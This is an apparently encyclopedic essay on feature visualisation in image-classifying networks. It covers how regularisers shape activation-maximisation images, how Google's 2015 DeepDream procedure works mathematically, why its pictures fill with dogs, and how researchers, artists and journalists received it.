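| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Fine-grained patterns |
| Removing weak pixels | Sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero | Faint patterns that fill the background |
| Removing pixels with little effect | Sets the pixels that contribute least to the activation to zero | Any pattern, faint or strong, that hardly matters to the unit |

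Decay applies the penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues one step at a time. A simple blur replaces each value in a row of pixels with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Stripes that alternate between 1 and −1 disappear, because ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, while stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 85% of their strength. Olah and colleagues object that blurring also weakens sharp edges that belong in the picture.

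The last two operations can remove different pixels. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 0.1x₃ and the image is (0.2, 0.1, 0.9). The third operation first removes the weakest pixel, x₂, although it contributes 0.4 to the activation. The fourth first removes the pixel that contributes least, x₃, which adds only 0.09 although it is the strongest. Measuring each contribution exactly in a deep network would require a separate run for every pixel, so Yosinski and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the pixel's values by their entries in the input gradient.

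The operations worked better together than separately, but applying some of them too strongly made the search fail or the images less clear. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked by eye four that complemented one another. Their favourite used a very slight decay and a blur every four steps, without removing any pixels. They wrote that a viewer could guess the class from a set of these images "in nearly every case". This was their own impression of images they had selected as interpretable, and they did not test it on volunteers.

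Yosinski and colleagues also challenged the common view that a discriminative network learns only what separates the classes, such as a jaguar's spots, and ignores that the animal has four legs. They suggested that earlier constraints had been too weak to reveal the other structure a network learns. Some of their beetle images had structure spanning more than 100 pixels, even though none of the four operations contains information about beetles. This is good evidence that the network had learned more than isolated local textures, but it does not show how much more.

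### How much of the picture comes from the regulariser

A regularised image is the result of a compromise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues expresses this in terms of probability: the search looks for an image with a high value of

log p(y|x) + log p(x)

The network supplies the first term. The second term describes which images the researcher considers plausible, and the regulariser roughly approximates it. Decay, for example, corresponds to assuming that pixel values follow a bell curve around the average image.

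Suppose there are only three possible images, and the search maximises the activation minus a penalty for roughness. The penalty can determine which image scores highest.

| Image | Activation | Roughness | Result, penalty × 1 | Result, penalty × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 45 | 5 | −130 |
| Stripes | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Smooth blob | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

For the same network, the search produces noise with no penalty, stripes with a weak penalty, and a blob with a strong one.

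Some features of the 2015 images clearly come from the regularisers. One of Yosinski and colleagues' four settings repeatedly blanks the 90% of pixels that contribute least, so a gorilla on an empty background made with that setting is not evidence that the network ignores backgrounds. The softness and lack of fine texture may likewise come from the blur.

Defenders of regularisers can reply that a regulariser only selects among images that already activate the unit. This selection may be harmless because, as Mahendran and Vedaldi argued, a regulariser can use the general properties of natural images to restore low-level detail that the classifier has discarded. On this view, the noise and the readable picture are both correct answers, so a researcher may as well choose the one that people can understand.

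*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) provides modern evidence that such readable answers exist. It used CLIP, a family of networks that convert images and captions into lists of numbers and give matching pairs similar lists. Fort and Whitaker looked for images whose list was close to that of a caption. Changing the pixels directly gave noise. They then built the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to the full 224 by 224, and changed all the layers at once while shifting the image and adding noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and views of Cambridge. The layering, shifts and noise contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcanoes' shape must come from CLIP. But Fort and Whitaker also added instructions that discouraged written words, because CLIP otherwise tended to spell out the caption in the image. They also found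 that some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason.

So a regulariser can bring out structure the network has learned. This defence is weaker when the penalty also lowers the activation, as in the 2014 supplement, because the image is then no longer among those that excite the unit most. In the invented example, if photographs often produce an activation of 15, the stripes are still an unusually strong stimulus, but the blob is not. Researchers can check this by reporting the activation next to the picture, as Berkes and Wiskott recommended for optimal stimuli.

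A critical essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also called *Feature Visualization*, points out that researchers keep adjusting their methods until the images look intelligible, so they cannot use that intelligibility as evidence that the units are intelligible. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, chose among 300 combinations, though they described this openly. The essay adds that no one has proved that the fine patterns a regulariser removes play no part in how networks classify real photographs. It accepts the images as exploratory work, which can suggest hypotheses about what a unit does but does not test them.

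Olah and colleagues tried to reduce noise without adding a penalty. They kept the quantity to be maximised the same but changed how far the search moves in each direction, so that fine patterns build up more slowly. This is closer to pure selection, because it can affect only which peak the search reaches. They could not tell whether the search reached a different peak or just reached the same one faster.

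The problem remains open. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list "regularization artifact" among the biases of activation maximisation, and propose to make the compromise explicit. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they look for the distribution closest to p whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

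q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and raising β shifts it towards images that activate the feature. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) + βs(x) minus a constant, almost the same sum as in the survey, but Zhou and colleagues draw many samples from q where earlier methods looked for a single peak. Nobody knows p exactly, so they use a learned image generator in its place, and a viewer still has to ask which details came from the generator.

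## Amplifying what a network finds in a photograph: the Google experiments of 2015

On 18 June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues published a set of image experiments on Google's research blog. Some continued the work on class images, starting from noise and searching for a picture of a named category. In the others, they took a photograph, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected, without naming a category. They called the technique "Inceptionism" after the network's architecture, which Szegedy and colleagues had codenamed Inception. GoogLeNet is one version of that architecture.

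### Bananas and dumbbells

To find out what sort of image a classifier would label "banana", Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and gradually changed it to make the classifier favour that label. This did not work well until they added a regulariser, which required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. The post gives no formula for the regulariser, so readers cannot tell how much it shaped the pictures.

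Mordvintsev and colleagues presented it as a surprise that networks trained only to tell images apart hold "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too". A classifier could in principle rely on much less, such as a patch of the right yellow. As with Yosinski and colleagues' beetles, the recognisable shape must come from the network, not the regulariser. Simonyan and colleagues' class images had already suggested this in 2013, and the post cites earlier work.

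They also stressed that class images could be used to check a network's training. In their example, a network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour and orientation don't matter. A picture of what the network associates with "fork" could show whether it has learned this.

The check revealed a fault with the class "dumbbell". Images made from one of Google's networks contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

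The association could arise from much weaker evidence than that. Suppose that 60% of dumbbell photographs show an arm, compared with 10% of all other photographs. Seeing an arm then multiplies the odds of "dumbbell" by six, so training will tend to give arms a positive weight even though many dumbbells appear without one. People often appear in ImageNet photographs labelled as something else. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, by Yang, Yau and colleagues, found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%, yet only three of the 1,000 classes (ballplayer, groom and scuba diver) are kinds of people.

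The dumbbell images are good evidence that the network had linked arms with dumbbells, since nothing else in the search would have produced an arm. They do not show how often this link causes mistakes. Measuring that would require testing the network on dumbbells without arms and on arms without dumbbells, and the post reports neither test.

Later researchers ran tests of this kind on other classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) presents photographs that show only something that often accompanies an object, yet four ImageNet classifiers assign them to the object's class. One such misleading feature is hands for the class "king snake", presumably because people hold the snakes up to the camera.

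Newer models that process both images and text also rely on such cues. *SpurLens* (2025) used a language model to propose 32 possible cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then measured how much each cue changed the accuracy with which five models recognised the object. For "dumbbell", the most influential cue was a kettlebell, a yoga block, a fitness tracker or floor tiles, depending on the model, with differences of 6 to 12.7 percentage points. Selecting the largest of many differences somewhat exaggerates the effect. But for "black grouse", the most influential cue was grass in all five models, with differences of 14.7 to 18 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

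### Amplifying without naming a target

In the new procedure, the researcher chooses only a starting image and a layer, and that layer's activations determine what to amplify. To make a dumbbell image, by contrast, the researcher decides in advance what should appear. Mordvintsev and colleagues described the result of the new procedure as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the procedure makes it look more like one, which makes the layer respond more strongly to the bird, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears.

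Programmers and artists asked how the images were made, and two weeks later Google released the code, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) announced in *DeepDream*. The code is a short notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, named after the neural network software it runs on. If the activations in the chosen layer are a₁, a₂ and so on, the quantity to be raised is

L = ½ Σ aᵢ²

The derivative of ½aᵢ² is simply aᵢ, so the gradient of L at that layer is the list of activations itself. The notebook therefore needs only one line to set the objective. It copies the layer's activations into the place where backpropagation expects to find a gradient. Backpropagation then carries them down to the pixels, which gives

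input gradient of L = Σ aᵢ × (input gradient of aᵢ)

Each unit contributes the change to the image that would raise its activation fastest, multiplied by its current activation. Strongly active units therefore have a large influence on the next step, and units at zero have none.

The notebook describes this as maximising the "L2 norm", which is the square root of Σ aᵢ². The gradient of the norm is the same list of activations divided by the norm, so it points in the same direction. Because the code also rescales every step to a fixed average size, the two objectives produce identical steps.

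A example with two units, each computing a weighted sum of the pixels, shows the effect. Their weight vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and they are at right angles), so adding one unit's pattern to the image does not affect the other unit. The starting photograph gives activations of 4 and 1. With a step size of 0.1 and no rescaling, the first step adds 0.4 of the first pattern and 0.1 of the second, and every step increases both activations by 10%.

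| Steps | First unit | Second unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, each step would add 0.1 to both units. After ten steps they would be at 5 and 2, still 3 apart. The procedure favours patterns already strong in the photograph because the objective squares the activations.

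Even so, the first unit in the table stays exactly four times as active as the second, so the stronger pattern does not drive out the weaker one. It can do so when the patterns conflict, for example because one needs light pixels where the other needs dark ones. Suppose the two weight vectors still have length 1, but the products of their weights, summed over the pixels, come to −0.5. The first step then takes the activations from 4 and 1 to 4.35 and 0.9. By the sixth step the second unit's total has fallen below zero, where a ReLU would switch the unit off and remove its influence. A patch of cloud that weakly suggests both a bird and a fish could turn entirely into a bird in this way.

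A bird in the finished picture therefore shows that bird-like patterns raise this layer's response when the search starts from this cloud, not that the network had recognised a bird in the cloud. The second unit in the table responded only weakly to the photograph, but it also ended up more than twice as active as before. The network could give the untouched photograph an entirely different label.

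*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) treats DeepDream as activation maximisation for a whole layer. This is accurate, but using a whole layer as the objective also changes what is being tested. DeepDream tests which of the layer's many responses to a particular image are easiest to strengthen.

### Jitter, scales and zooming

The released code does not penalize unnatural images. The photograph supplies much of the natural structure, and the notebook lists three "simple tricks" that improve the pictures: shifting the image at random, rescaling the steps, and working at several sizes.

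The random shift, or *jitter*, moves the whole image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically before each step and moves it back afterwards. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. Any checkerboard noise in the gradient therefore falls on different pixels at each step and tends to average out, while a pattern that excites the layer wherever it lies keeps building up. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* still uses the technique, with a jitter of 26 pixels, to make class images from a later Inception network.

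Each step is also scaled so that pixel values change by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Without this scaling, the steps would be tiny in a layer with weak gradients and very large in one with strong gradients. In the two-unit example, it would make each unit's activation rise by a fixed amount per step instead of by 10%, but the first unit would still be four times as active as the second.

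The code runs the ascent at four sizes, which the notebook calls "octaves", each 1.4 times as large as the one before. Its example is a photograph of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high:

1. Shrink the photograph to about 373 by 210 pixels and take ten steps.
2. Subtract the shrunken photograph from the result, which leaves only the detail that the ascent has added.
3. Enlarge this detail by a factor of 1.4 and add it to a version of the original photograph at the new size.
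4. Take ten more steps, and continue in the same way up to full size.

A unit takes its input from a patch with a fixed number of pixels, so the patch covers more of the scene when the image is smaller. A patch 100 pixels wide covers about a quarter of the smallest version of the sky but only a tenth of the full-size one. A bird 100 pixels wide formed at the smallest size is about 274 pixels wide by the end, and the later rounds add feathers and eyes at finer scales. Going back to the original photograph at each size preserves the fine detail that shrinking removed. Chollet's (2016) *Deep Dream*, a version written for the Keras software library, also works from the smallest scale to the largest.

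The number of steps affects how much of the photograph survives. According to *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016), after many steps every region moves towards some strongly activating feature, "essentially making something out of nothing". The paper also reports that the procedure tends to replace the original colours with contrasting bands, except in objects such as fire engines, which colour helps to identify.

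DeepDream can generate an endless film by repeatedly zooming in. The program enlarges the finished picture by about 5%, crops it to its old size, and runs DeepDream on it again. Each frame keeps the central 95% of the previous one's width, so after 14 frames less than half the width of the original photograph remains in view. After 100 frames only 0.6% remains, or about six of the original 1,024 pixels stretched across the whole picture, so almost everything visible has come from DeepDream.

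According to the notebook, some patterns turn up more often than others in these films, "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. The idea fits the mathematics, since each run strengthens whatever the previous run strengthened. But the notebook contains no count of the patterns or comparison of runs from different images, so the idea remains a suggestion.

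### What low and high layers produced

When Mordvintsev and colleagues chose lower layers, the procedure produced strokes and simple ornamental patterns, as they showed with a photograph of grazing antelopes and a painting by Georges Seurat. Higher layers produced complex features and sometimes whole objects. In an image of clouds, for example, animals appeared, including mixtures that the post labels "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish".

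The photograph also influenced the results. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. This is expected, because the objective lets a unit influence a step only if the image activates it at least slightly.

Mordvintsev and colleagues said the technique gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are. That modest claim is reasonable, but they chose the examples themselves and reported no activations, so the pictures alone cannot show how typical the progression from strokes to animals is.

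*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) had already provided better evidence that units in later layers respond to more complex things. The researchers asked paid workers to look at the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit, name what they had in common, and mark any that did not fit. The workers saw only the part of each image that had activated the unit. The researchers kept the units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the description, about 60% of the units in each layer. More of these units responded to colours and simple elements such as lines in the early layers, and more responded to objects and scenes in the later layers. The researchers' networks had AlexNet's design rather than GoogLeNet's, but they showed the same progression that the Google pictures suggest.

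Choosing a different layer can also bring out things that the popular images rarely show. For *Deepdream prototypes*, a series of artworks made with the released code, Kogan (2015) alternated between layers while zooming. Enhancing one of the earlier layers produced shapes like chalices. Kogan took these for one of the network's "lesser-seen classes", but an early layer has no units for classes. The chalice shapes may have formed as the layer's curves and edges built up over many frames.

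A single picture can mislead about what a layer has learned. *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) ran DeepDream on a photograph of the Aztec sun stone, one layer at a time. One result contained spheres, and the paper concludes that the layer had learned the concept of a sphere. But the sun stone is a disc covered in circular carvings, so the round shapes may come largely from the photograph. The conclusion would be safer if the same layer also produced spheres from a picture of a forest.

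The objective also limits what the pictures show. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* points out that they show a "layer bias", a strongly activating state that gradient ascent tends to find, rather than the full range of patterns a layer can encode. A layer may have hundreds of feature maps that never appear in a DeepDream picture because other patterns are easier to strengthen. A picture without umbrellas is therefore no evidence that the layer has no units for umbrellas.

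### A network trained on places

For their last experiment, Mordvintsev and colleagues started the zooming loop from random noise instead of a photograph. They used a network trained on Places, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of scenes, and the pictures filled with brightly coloured architecture. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) likewise reports that networks trained on Places produce arches and windows, whereas networks trained on ImageNet produce dogs.

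The experimenter affects how these pictures look by choosing the layer, the number of steps and the sizes to work at. The post therefore overstates the network's role when it calls them "purely the result of the neural network" because the starting noise shows nothing recognisable. The arches, though, must come from the training on Places.

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same design, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half of them ImageNet photographs of objects and half photographs of scenes, and picked out the 100 that most activated each layer. At the second pooling layer, 55 of the 100 images came from ImageNet for the object network and 47 for the scene network. At the last layer before the class scores, the numbers were 78 and 24. The early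 layers had become similar despite the different training sets, but the later layers had specialised, so changing the training set matters most to the DeepDream pictures made from higher layers.

### Why there are so many dogs

As people made more pictures from the higher layers of the ImageNet network, they found more dogs in them. Mordvintsev and colleagues explained the animals in the clouds by saying that the network "was trained mostly on images of animals". If they meant the ImageNet network in the released notebook, this is an exaggeration. ImageNet's official class list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes 398 animal classes out of 1,000. No class has more than 1,300 training images, so animals can make up at most about 40% of the training images.

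Hertzmann, in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, traces the dogs in DeepDream's images to a decision by the organisers of the ImageNet competition. They wanted to test fine distinctions, such as telling a miniature schnauzer from a Dalmatian, as well as coarse ones, such as telling a lobster from a teakettle. Earlier tests of fine distinctions had used birds or styles of clothing, and the ImageNet organisers chose dogs. Hertzmann estimates that dogs made up 12% of the competition's images.

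Russakovsky and colleagues confirm this history in the original description of the dataset, reporting that in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 of the 1,000 classes with dog breeds, which they say brought the total to 120. The class list differs slightly. It contains 118 breeds of domestic dog, of which 29 were already there and 89 were new, plus three wild species: the dingo, the dhole (the 90th new class) and the African hunting dog. Dogs make up about 12% of the classes on either count.

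The dogs in DeepDream come from the competition's main list of 1,000 classes. Rhizome (2015), a digital art organisation, instead attributed them to a bonus task in 2012 that asked teams to sort photographs into 120 kinds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues describe this as a separate trial task, although the organisers had changed the main list for the same purpose. The training images also included three classes of people, as well as the faces that Yang and colleagues counted, although Rhizome thought they contained no humans.

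The objective explains how 12% of the classes can dominate so many pictures. *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* argues that learning to separate the dog breeds takes up a large part of the network's capacity, so many units respond to dogs' faces and body parts. DeepDream adds up the influence of all these units. Suppose a patch of an image gives an activation of 1 in each of ten units that respond to the same dog-like pattern, and an activation of 2 in a single teapot unit, whose pattern is at right angles to the dog pattern. If all the weight vectors have length 1, the dog units together add 10 times their pattern to the gradient, and the teapot unit adds 2 times its own. With a step size of 0.1, the activation of each dog unit doubles to 2, while that of the teapot unit rises only to 2.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to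 0.2 in one step.

*Sensory Optimization* describes how DeepDream turned the meatballs in a photograph into dogs' heads. The two pictures look much alike from a distance, but close up the altered one is full of eyes, scales and insect legs. People may see a face in just two well-placed dark spots, so they may also notice dogs more readily than other patterns that DeepDream has strengthened just as much.

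Changing the training data gives the best evidence that the dogs come from ImageNet rather than from the procedure. The images Hertzmann shows from networks trained on cars and on places contain other structures instead. The pictures were selected, but the difference is large and agrees with Zhou and colleagues' measurements.

It is less clear which property of the dog classes matters. Hertzmann mostly stresses frequency, comparing the network to a person who had seen dogs 12% of the time all their life. *Sensory Optimization* stresses the distinctions the network has to make, and says that the images reflect the ones the network "cares most about". Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because household objects also fill many classes but rarely appear in the images. Hertzmann suggests that this is because they have little in common visually, while all birds, for example, have eyes and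 beaks. To separate the two explanations, one could train two networks on the same photographs, one with a label for each breed and the other with the single label "dog", and run DeepDream on both. If the second network produced far fewer dogs, the main cause would be the fine distinctions. If it produced about as many, the main cause would be the number of dog photographs.

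## What the researchers and first viewers said about motives and meaning

The June 2015 post lists possible uses for DeepDream but doesn't describe how it originated. Alexander Mordvintsev told that story in later interviews, and the published versions differ. People who saw the pictures disagreed about what they were looking at.

### Two accounts of one night in Zurich

Arthur I. Miller, a historian of science, interviewed Mordvintsev for the book *The Artist in the Machine*. In Miller's account, Mordvintsev joined Google in Zurich hoping to work on computer vision, but the company put him on SafeSearch, the team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. He became obsessed with what happens in a network's *hidden layers*, those between the input and the output. This was not part of his job, but Google let engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects.

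Just after midnight on 18 May 2015, Mordvintsev woke up thinking he had heard a noise and checked the flat for an intruder. He found none, but as he stood in the living room, dozens of "very beautiful ideas" came to him and he sat down to program. His first test image was a photograph of a cat and a beagle, cropped to show only the cat. After several passes, the cat had turned into a "nightmare beast" with two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches.

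*DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019), an article for the art website Artnome, quotes Mordvintsev giving a different account. He said he was attempting *super-resolution*, which means enlarging a photograph and filling in plausible fine detail. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected".

| | Miller | Bailey |
|---|---|---|
| What woke him | A noise in the flat | A nightmare |
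| Time | Woke just after midnight, still writing at 2:00 a.m. | Began the experiment at 2:00 a.m. |
| The idea | Came suddenly | Had been in his mind "for quite a while" |
| The aim | To explore the hidden layers | To add detail to a photograph |

Both accounts depend on one man's memory, and small differences about noises and times are normal in a story told years later. The difference about the aim matters more. In Miller's version the pictures came from a deliberate attempt to look inside a network, while in Bailey's they were a surprise from an experiment with another purpose.

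Both could be true, since someone curious about hidden layers might try a trained network on a task it was not built for. The released code fits the super-resolution story, because it enlarges a photograph in stages and adds detail at each size. Other evidence suggests that Mordvintsev was interested in what networks had learned before he made DeepDream. Kate Vass Galerie's *Collector's Choice* (2025) shows pictures by him titled *1000 classes*, dated January 2015 and labelled "just before DeepDream". Judging by the title, they are probably class images for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Verse's *DeepDream by Alexander Mordvintsev*, a page on a digital art website, also says that he originally meant to build a tool for understanding image-recognition networks. But the gallery and the website both present his work to collectors and probably got their information from him, so they are not independent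 sources.

The date is also uncertain. Verse says a picture that Mordvintsev made on 18 May 2021 marks the sixth anniversary of DeepDream's creation, which agrees with Miller. But *Custard Apple*, one of the early pictures in Bailey's article, is dated 16 May 2015. If it is an amplified photograph, Mordvintsev had the procedure at least two days before the night that Miller describes. However, "custard apple" is also one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the picture may instead be a class image like those from January, in which case the dates do not conflict.

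Miller also writes that when Mordvintsev posted his pictures on an internal website, it was late afternoon in California and Google's headquarters was "in full swing". But 18 May 2015 was a Monday, so 2:00 a.m. that day in Zurich was 5:00 p.m. on Sunday in California. Perhaps the night began on Monday evening and Mordvintsev wrote the program early on Tuesday, or perhaps Miller added the busy office for effect.

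### What was new in the procedure

Miller contrasts Mordvintsev with a team at Oxford, evidently Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had reconstructed photographs from a network's layers. According to Miller, the Oxford researchers adjusted the connections between neurons, and Mordvintsev's great idea was to keep the connections fixed and change the image. Both claims are wrong, because the Oxford researchers also kept the connections fixed and changed the image, as Simonyan and colleagues had done in 2013, Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and Williams in 1986. In the same month as the Google post, Yosinski and colleagues treated optimising the image as an established idea whose "previous versions" had given less recognisable results. The Google post itself cites four earlier works next to its image of a banana.

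DeepDream was new in using the photograph's own activations to determine what to amplify. Erhan and colleagues had chosen a unit in advance, and Simonyan and colleagues had chosen a class. Mahendran and Vedaldi also took their target from a photograph, but they tried to match it. If a layer of two units responds to a photograph with activations of 4 and 1, a reconstruction searches for an image that also gives 4 and 1, so the original photograph would be a perfect answer. DeepDream instead changes the photograph to push the activations towards 4.4 and 1.1 and then higher, with a new target at every step. Miller quotes Mordvintsev's modest account of his contribution: others had made many suggestions for understanding neural networks, and "Mine was very practical."

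### From an internal post to Reddit

The pictures spread quickly inside Google. The June post credits examples to two other engineers, Günther Noack and Matthew McNaughton. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Google researcher, commented that colleagues had printed some of the pictures as giant posters.

The public first saw one of these images through a leak. Vice's *Was This Psychedelic Image Made by Man or Machine* describes an unsigned picture of squirrels, slugs, dogs, tiny horse legs and many eyes. Someone posted it on Reddit with a caption saying a computer had created it "on its own", and it soon spread to Twitter and Tumblr. Some Reddit users suspected a hoax by a human artist. Others thought the repeated eyes looked like the work of an algorithm, and cited research papers with similar pictures. People also ran the image through Google's search engine but could not find its source.

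An unnamed insider told Vice that the picture was one engineer's private joke, made with a program that replaced human features with animal ones, and that someone else had leaked it. The description of the program is doubtful if it refers to DeepDream, because the released code contains no instruction about human features. It is also unclear why the picture became public. The blog post *Inceptionism and learning envy* called it "apparently a deliberate leak", but gave no evidence. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one user wondered whether it was a marketing ploy, and another replied that no marketing department would have approved such a nightmarish picture.

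Google's post followed within days. It is dated 18 June, although KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* gives 17 June. Time zones probably explain the difference, since *Teaching the machine to hallucinate* (2015) shows that users of the discussion site MetaFilter were already commenting late on the evening of the 17th. KQED counted 2,324 comments on the post, ranging from thoughtful remarks to "Should I be scared?"

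When Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code on 1 July, they asked people to tag their pictures #deepdream "so other researchers can check them out too". Many people who used it were not researchers. The company Psychic VR Lab set up a web page where anyone could upload a photograph. Later that month The Neurocritic (2015), a blog about neuroscience, reported that the page held more than 300,000 images.

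### The artists who took it up

On 3 July, two days after the code came out, CGPress' *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015) reported on a video by the London artist Memo Akten. Tyka's *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016) names Amanda Peterson, Samim Winiger, Kyle McDonald and Gene Kogan among the others who began experimenting immediately. In February 2016 Google announced that 29 works made with neural networks would be exhibited at the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts in San Francisco and auctioned to benefit the foundation. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) later called all this "a small art movement".

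Mario Klingemann, another artist, told Bailey that the leaked creature had convinced him that something very different was coming. To run the code, he had to install the software Caffe, which he found painful, and give up his prejudice against the programming language Python. He then looked for ways out of what he called "PuppySlug territory", after the popular name for the creatures, part dog and part slug, that filled so many of the pictures. He trained his own networks, including one trained on album covers. It had a category for skulls, and with DeepDream it tended to turn any face into a skull. He also switched off selected activations, a method he called "neural lobotomy", which produced unusual textures.

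Klingemann's account supports the explanation that the dogs came from the training data, since he got different pictures when he used new data. It also shows that artists were running informal experiments on networks, though they were looking for interesting images and had no need to record how often each change worked.

Bailey had thought releasing the code was a mistake, because so many people used it that the style became kitsch within months. Mordvintsev disagreed. He said people had written to tell him that DeepDream led them into machine learning, and some of them into doctoral research. He also said the same network could still produce "a beautiful universe of patterns" for anyone who was more selective.

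### A diagnostic tool

In the June post, Mordvintsev and colleagues gave practical reasons for their work. They wrote that the techniques help to explain how networks carry out difficult classification tasks, to improve network designs, and to check what a network has learned during training.

The philosopher Andy Clark gave the fullest version of this reading in *Imaging Deep Learning*, in December 2015. He started from the problem of "knowledge-opacity", which is that deep networks learn to do impressive things without revealing what knowledge they rely on. He considered this dangerous as well as disappointing, because such systems were already used in lending and health care. He called the technique behind the Google pictures "neuroimaging for the artificial brain". He found the pictures beautiful, but thought their main value was in showing what a network knows at each layer.

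The comparison to a brain scan is a little off, because a scan records activity while a person looks at something, whereas DeepDream changes the network's input image to increase the activity. Recording activity is easy in an artificial network, since a program can read every activation directly. DeepDream is closer to the physiologists' search for an optimal stimulus.

Vanhoucke went further than Clark in a comment that a Hacker News user copied into the thread. He wrote that he had never understood why people call neural networks black boxes, since one can "query the model" simply by following gradients. Another user objected that this is not special to neural networks, because the chain rule applies to any differentiable function. The user also pointed out that one learns little about a function from a single input and its output. For example, knowing that cos(0) = 1 reveals almost nothing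 about the cosine, even though 0 is one of its peaks. The objection is strong because a DeepDream picture is also a single point, reached from one photograph.

Some artists had made similar pictures earlier in 2015. Adam Harvey, Mike Krieger and Trevor Paglen worked backwards from a machine vision system to its typical image of a "goldfish", an orange blur on a blank background. Rhizome, whose conference had brought them together, said they were more interested in how such systems might be changing visual culture than in the system's accuracy.

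### Seeing shapes in clouds

*Pareidolia* is the tendency to see a meaningful pattern, such as a face or an animal, where there is none. The June post compares DeepDream to children finding shapes in clouds, and says that even a fairly simple network can "over-interpret an image". By October 2015 the website Door of Perception had used the phrase "algorithmic pareidolia" and drawn a lesson about people from it: "You can only see what you were trained to see." Google Arts & Culture uses the same phrase for Mordvintsev's work in *The story of deep neural networks and hallucinogenic images*, a page about a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London.

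The comparison with seeing shapes in clouds fits only DeepDream's first step, in which a unit responds weakly to a bird-like cloud. DeepDream then redraws the cloud until anyone can see the bird, so seeing one is no longer a mistake. A Hacker News user made the comparison more exact with the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in ink blots. In this version, DeepDream is like moving the ink after each answer until the blot looks more like what the person named.

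Akten applied the idea to the people looking at the finished pictures. In the commentary on his video *Journey through the layers of the mind* (memo.tv, 2015), he admits that everybody hates DeepDream, but says he loves it for "the poetry of what's happening inside the algorithm". People say they see a puppy-slug or a bird-lizard in the results, but Akten objects that "there's no such thing as a 'puppy-slug'". In his view, the images are noise with particular distributions. The algorithm strengthens some features that the network weakly detected, the viewer's brain registers those features, and the viewer then projects meaning onto the picture. He called this a duet between an artificial network and a biological one, and used it as a metaphor for confirmation bias, the habit of finding support for what one already believes.

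Akten is right about the puppy-slug. ImageNet has no class for it, and DeepDream's objective doesn't require the parts of a picture to form one animal. A puppy-like muzzle may raise some activations and a slug-like body others, and the viewer joins them into a single creature with a name. The June post encouraged this by printing labels such as "Pig-Snail" under its examples. Showing people the pictures without labels and asking them to name what they see would reveal how much the labels contribute.

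The images are more than noise, though. The muzzle is in the pixels whether or not anyone looks at it, and another network trained on dogs might well respond to it too. Akten's own explanation depends on this, since the viewer's brain can only register puppy-like features if the picture contains them.

### Dreams and drugs

Google's researchers introduced the word "dreams", in quotation marks, for the pictures that started from random noise, and two weeks later they named the code DeepDream. Journalists were less careful. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* said that Google's servers "dream as well". In a picture feature for TIME, *See the Fantastically Weird Images Google's Self-Evolving Software Made*, Luckerson (2015) said that the software learns the same way a human brain does. Miller asked whether Mordvintsev had found a way to look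 into "the machine's unconscious".

The word "dream" suits how the pictures look better than how they are made. People dream unprompted and with little input from their eyes, whereas a trained classifier runs only when someone starts it. In DeepDream, a separate program alters the picture, usually starting from a photograph that a person chose.

Vanhoucke preferred the phrase "guided hallucination", and many early viewers compared the pictures to the effects of psychedelic drugs. One Hacker News user said that many hallucinations begin as noise in the visual field, which turns into loose forms and then into geometric patterns, much like the feedback loop in the June post. Another recognised the rainbow-coloured fringes around objects. A third said the likeness was "hardly coincidental", because the visual cortex had inspired the design of these networks.

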